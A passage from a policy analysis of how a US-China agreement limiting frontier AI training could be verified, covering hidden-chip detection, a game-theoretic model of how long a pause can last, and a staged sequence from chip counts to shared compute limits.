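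An agreement would fail first at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15% of which it had traced to known large data centres. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. The 15% figure overstates the problem because Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites in public records, while an inspectorate would also have compulsory declarations and intelligence reports. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

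Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building that small. In one test, a program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, but smaller sites do look more ordinary. The table describes them and gives the time each would need to break the proposed limits at 40% utilisation.

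| H100s at a hidden site | Power | What an observer might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 289 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
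| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A low limit on computation is much harder to verify than a high one. Satellites would be a reasonable first check on a limit of 10^27 operations, because a cheat would need an enormous site to pass it within a year. They would be nearly useless for a limit of 10^24, because hardware that fits in a shipping container could pass it in ten months. Electricity records help, but a steady draw of 10 MW could also come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine.

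These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But if governments controlled all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would have to search for it only once.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Suppose two countries stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, perhaps to run existing models. Each month, either country would have more computing power to cheat with. In the economics paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long such a pause could last.

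In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. Learning from the leader gets harder as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from that learning to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up, *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%.

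Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast, which halves *u* to about 1.96. Its catch-up time falls to 8.2 months, or to 5.1 months if it starts cheating after two years. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' AI models has not changed, but the leader has less than half the time to notice cheating and respond.

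To see whether a country would cheat, Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma like the one earlier, with invented payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without being caught in time 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat before it catches up, the race resumes and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of that is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

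When the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors have to find cheating faster to keep the chance at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough inspection | Still worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
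| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops paying for itself after 18.9 months. That date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
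| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The last row shows the risk of selling chips to China to win its consent. A follower that had equal computing power but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could still start if inspections cost half as much, so cheap verification ought to come before large chip sales.

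The dates deserve little weight, because Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would usually not be caught. If both countries wanted at least a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, inspection would cost 5.2 at the start, far more than the 1.5 that either would accept.

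A country that overtook a paused rival also might not gain anything lasting. In Gan's example, even if the leader did not notice the follower's progress and waited out a 36-month pause, it would still be first to build AI better than any human scientist. Overtaking matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance in a war.

A more dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan's payoffs assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in the scenario the paper draws on, the risk is 80% for a race from the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let a cheat win than race again, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

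The model also assumes that a cheat can use all the computing power of its normal research programme. Monitoring computing sites would prevent that. If a follower had hidden only a tenth of its chips, it would take about 20 months to catch up instead of 12, by the simple formula, assuming it could still learn from the leader as fast. Limits on chip production would help too, because catch-up time would stop falling if the follower's computing power stopped growing. Finding hidden chips and limiting production of new ones would therefore let a pause last longer, as well as helping to catch individual cheats.

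This matters for long pauses like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. In that plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year pause would probably need production limits, much cheaper inspections, or both.

### What could make an agreement impossible

Governments may want to restrain AI later even if they do not now. Barnett, who also helped write the treaty proposal, lists the changes that could remove that option and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

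| Hard to undo | Change |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need less compute; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spread among unknown owners; many more chip factories; training across many small sites; public dependence on AI |
| Possible | Tampering with monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection |

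The creation of a dangerous model may matter most to whether countries can reach an agreement. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive, so a government could delete its copy but couldn't prove to a rival that no others existed. Inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster able to run the model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could greatly speed up the development of a harmful successor, so the chance for an agreement could disappear before any model could directly cause a catastrophe.

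A state that expected a treaty would have a reason to stockpile chips before signing. A long public negotiation could therefore increase the hidden stock of chips, unless governments started recording chip sales before they discussed a ban.

Barnett's list suggests that governments should start with chip records. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind after an election or a frightening accident, but nobody can easily reconstruct where ten million chips went. Records also help enforce export controls, so a government would lose little by keeping them even if no treaty followed.

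### A sequence from licences to shared limits

Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages. The two governments could start with the controls and channels they already have, and each step would make the next easier to check.

| Step | What each side declares | What they trade | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the channel | Which incidents it will report and how it tests new models | Nothing | Reports against what each already knows |
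| 2. Count | AI sites above 10 MW, their owners and numbers of chips | No new American chip controls for six months, for a fixed monthly quantity of rare-earth exports | Satellite images, electricity use and sales records |
| 3. Visit | Chip serial numbers at a few commercial sites | More American computing power for Chinese customers to rent, for inspections in both countries | Random samples of chips |
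| 4. Cap | Planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP | A shared ban above 10^27, then chip exports to monitored Chinese sites | Power, network traffic and reruns of declared training |
| 5. Tighten | Smaller sites and chip factories' output | Lower limits in both countries | Resident inspectors and searches for hidden sites |

The two countries would give up almost nothing by defining incidents and comparing safety tests, and Bessent has already proposed part of this. The count of large sites starts at 10 MW because satellites can check declarations above that size. If China left out a site that American satellites could see, Washington would learn that the declaration was incomplete before it had given up any chips. China could check American declarations in the same way.

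The third step would use the November 2026 rule as leverage. Washington could license a provider to rent a Chinese company ten times the current limit of about 758 H100s, at a site in Singapore that both governments could inspect. In return, China would let inspectors count chips at some of its own commercial sites. The United States would have to open some of its sites too, because otherwise the arrangement would be another American export condition.

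The two governments would slow the leading developers only in the fourth step. A limit of 10^27 is high enough that inspectors could check compliance by monitoring large sites, and probably low enough to prevent the next increase in training size. It would have to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chip exports come after the ban because they are the hardest concession to reverse, and the chips should go only to sites that inspectors already monitor.

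Each commitment could expire after six months unless both governments renewed it. That would let either government leave without a crisis, and both could use the renewal dates to lower limits or speed up inspections as computing power grew. But if each step took a year, the ban would not start until around 2030, and by then better methods might have made a limit of 10^27 FLOP far too high.

### Objections from both sides

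Governments have accepted foreign inspectors before when the inspections were mutual and narrow, though either government might still object that they would violate its sovereignty. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Utah while American inspectors watched one in Votkinsk. They checked what left the buildings without studying everything inside. Inspectors at a data centre could begin with the number of chips and the power supply, and leave customers' data alone. Proving what the chips were doing would require more access, and Gan notes that the model leaves out the security risk of giving a rival that access.

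Military sites are harder to verify, because neither country will let the other's inspectors into a classified data centre. Barnett points out that even a state with nothing to hide would have trouble proving it. The two sides could allow each other a small military exemption and track chip deliveries to keep it small. An exemption of 1,000 H100s would be tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which the chips would take 80 years to reach. But they could pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would need access to military sites or very good intelligence about them.

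China could object, with good reason, that a freeze would make its second place permanent. In Gan's model, if the leader had a 55% share of control after a race instead of 50%, the agreement would stop holding after 10.8 months, because the follower would gain less from restraint. At 60%, it would last only 2.9 months. But sending China enough chips to catch up would shorten the warning time. A better offer would be access to finished models and to computing power for permitted uses, such as medicine or industry, at monitored sites. Beijing might still refuse, because Washington could withdraw that access, and the sudden suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly it might do so.

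American critics would make the reverse complaint, that a deal gives up a lead in exchange for promises. The sequence partly addresses this, because the other side would have to provide information before being offered chips. It cannot satisfy critics who think winning the race is worth any risk, and on that view they would be right to oppose the whole idea.

China has good reason to distrust monitoring devices designed in the United States, and has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20. Each side could instead build its own instruments to measure power and network traffic outside the chips, and let the other side take apart a random sample of them. These instruments could also cover Huawei's chips, which American security features do not. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether measurements taken outside the chips can cover every case. If they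 can't, Barnett's last resort is to switch off the disputed chips and let the rival confirm that they have no power. This is easy to check, but it gives up everything the chips could have earned.
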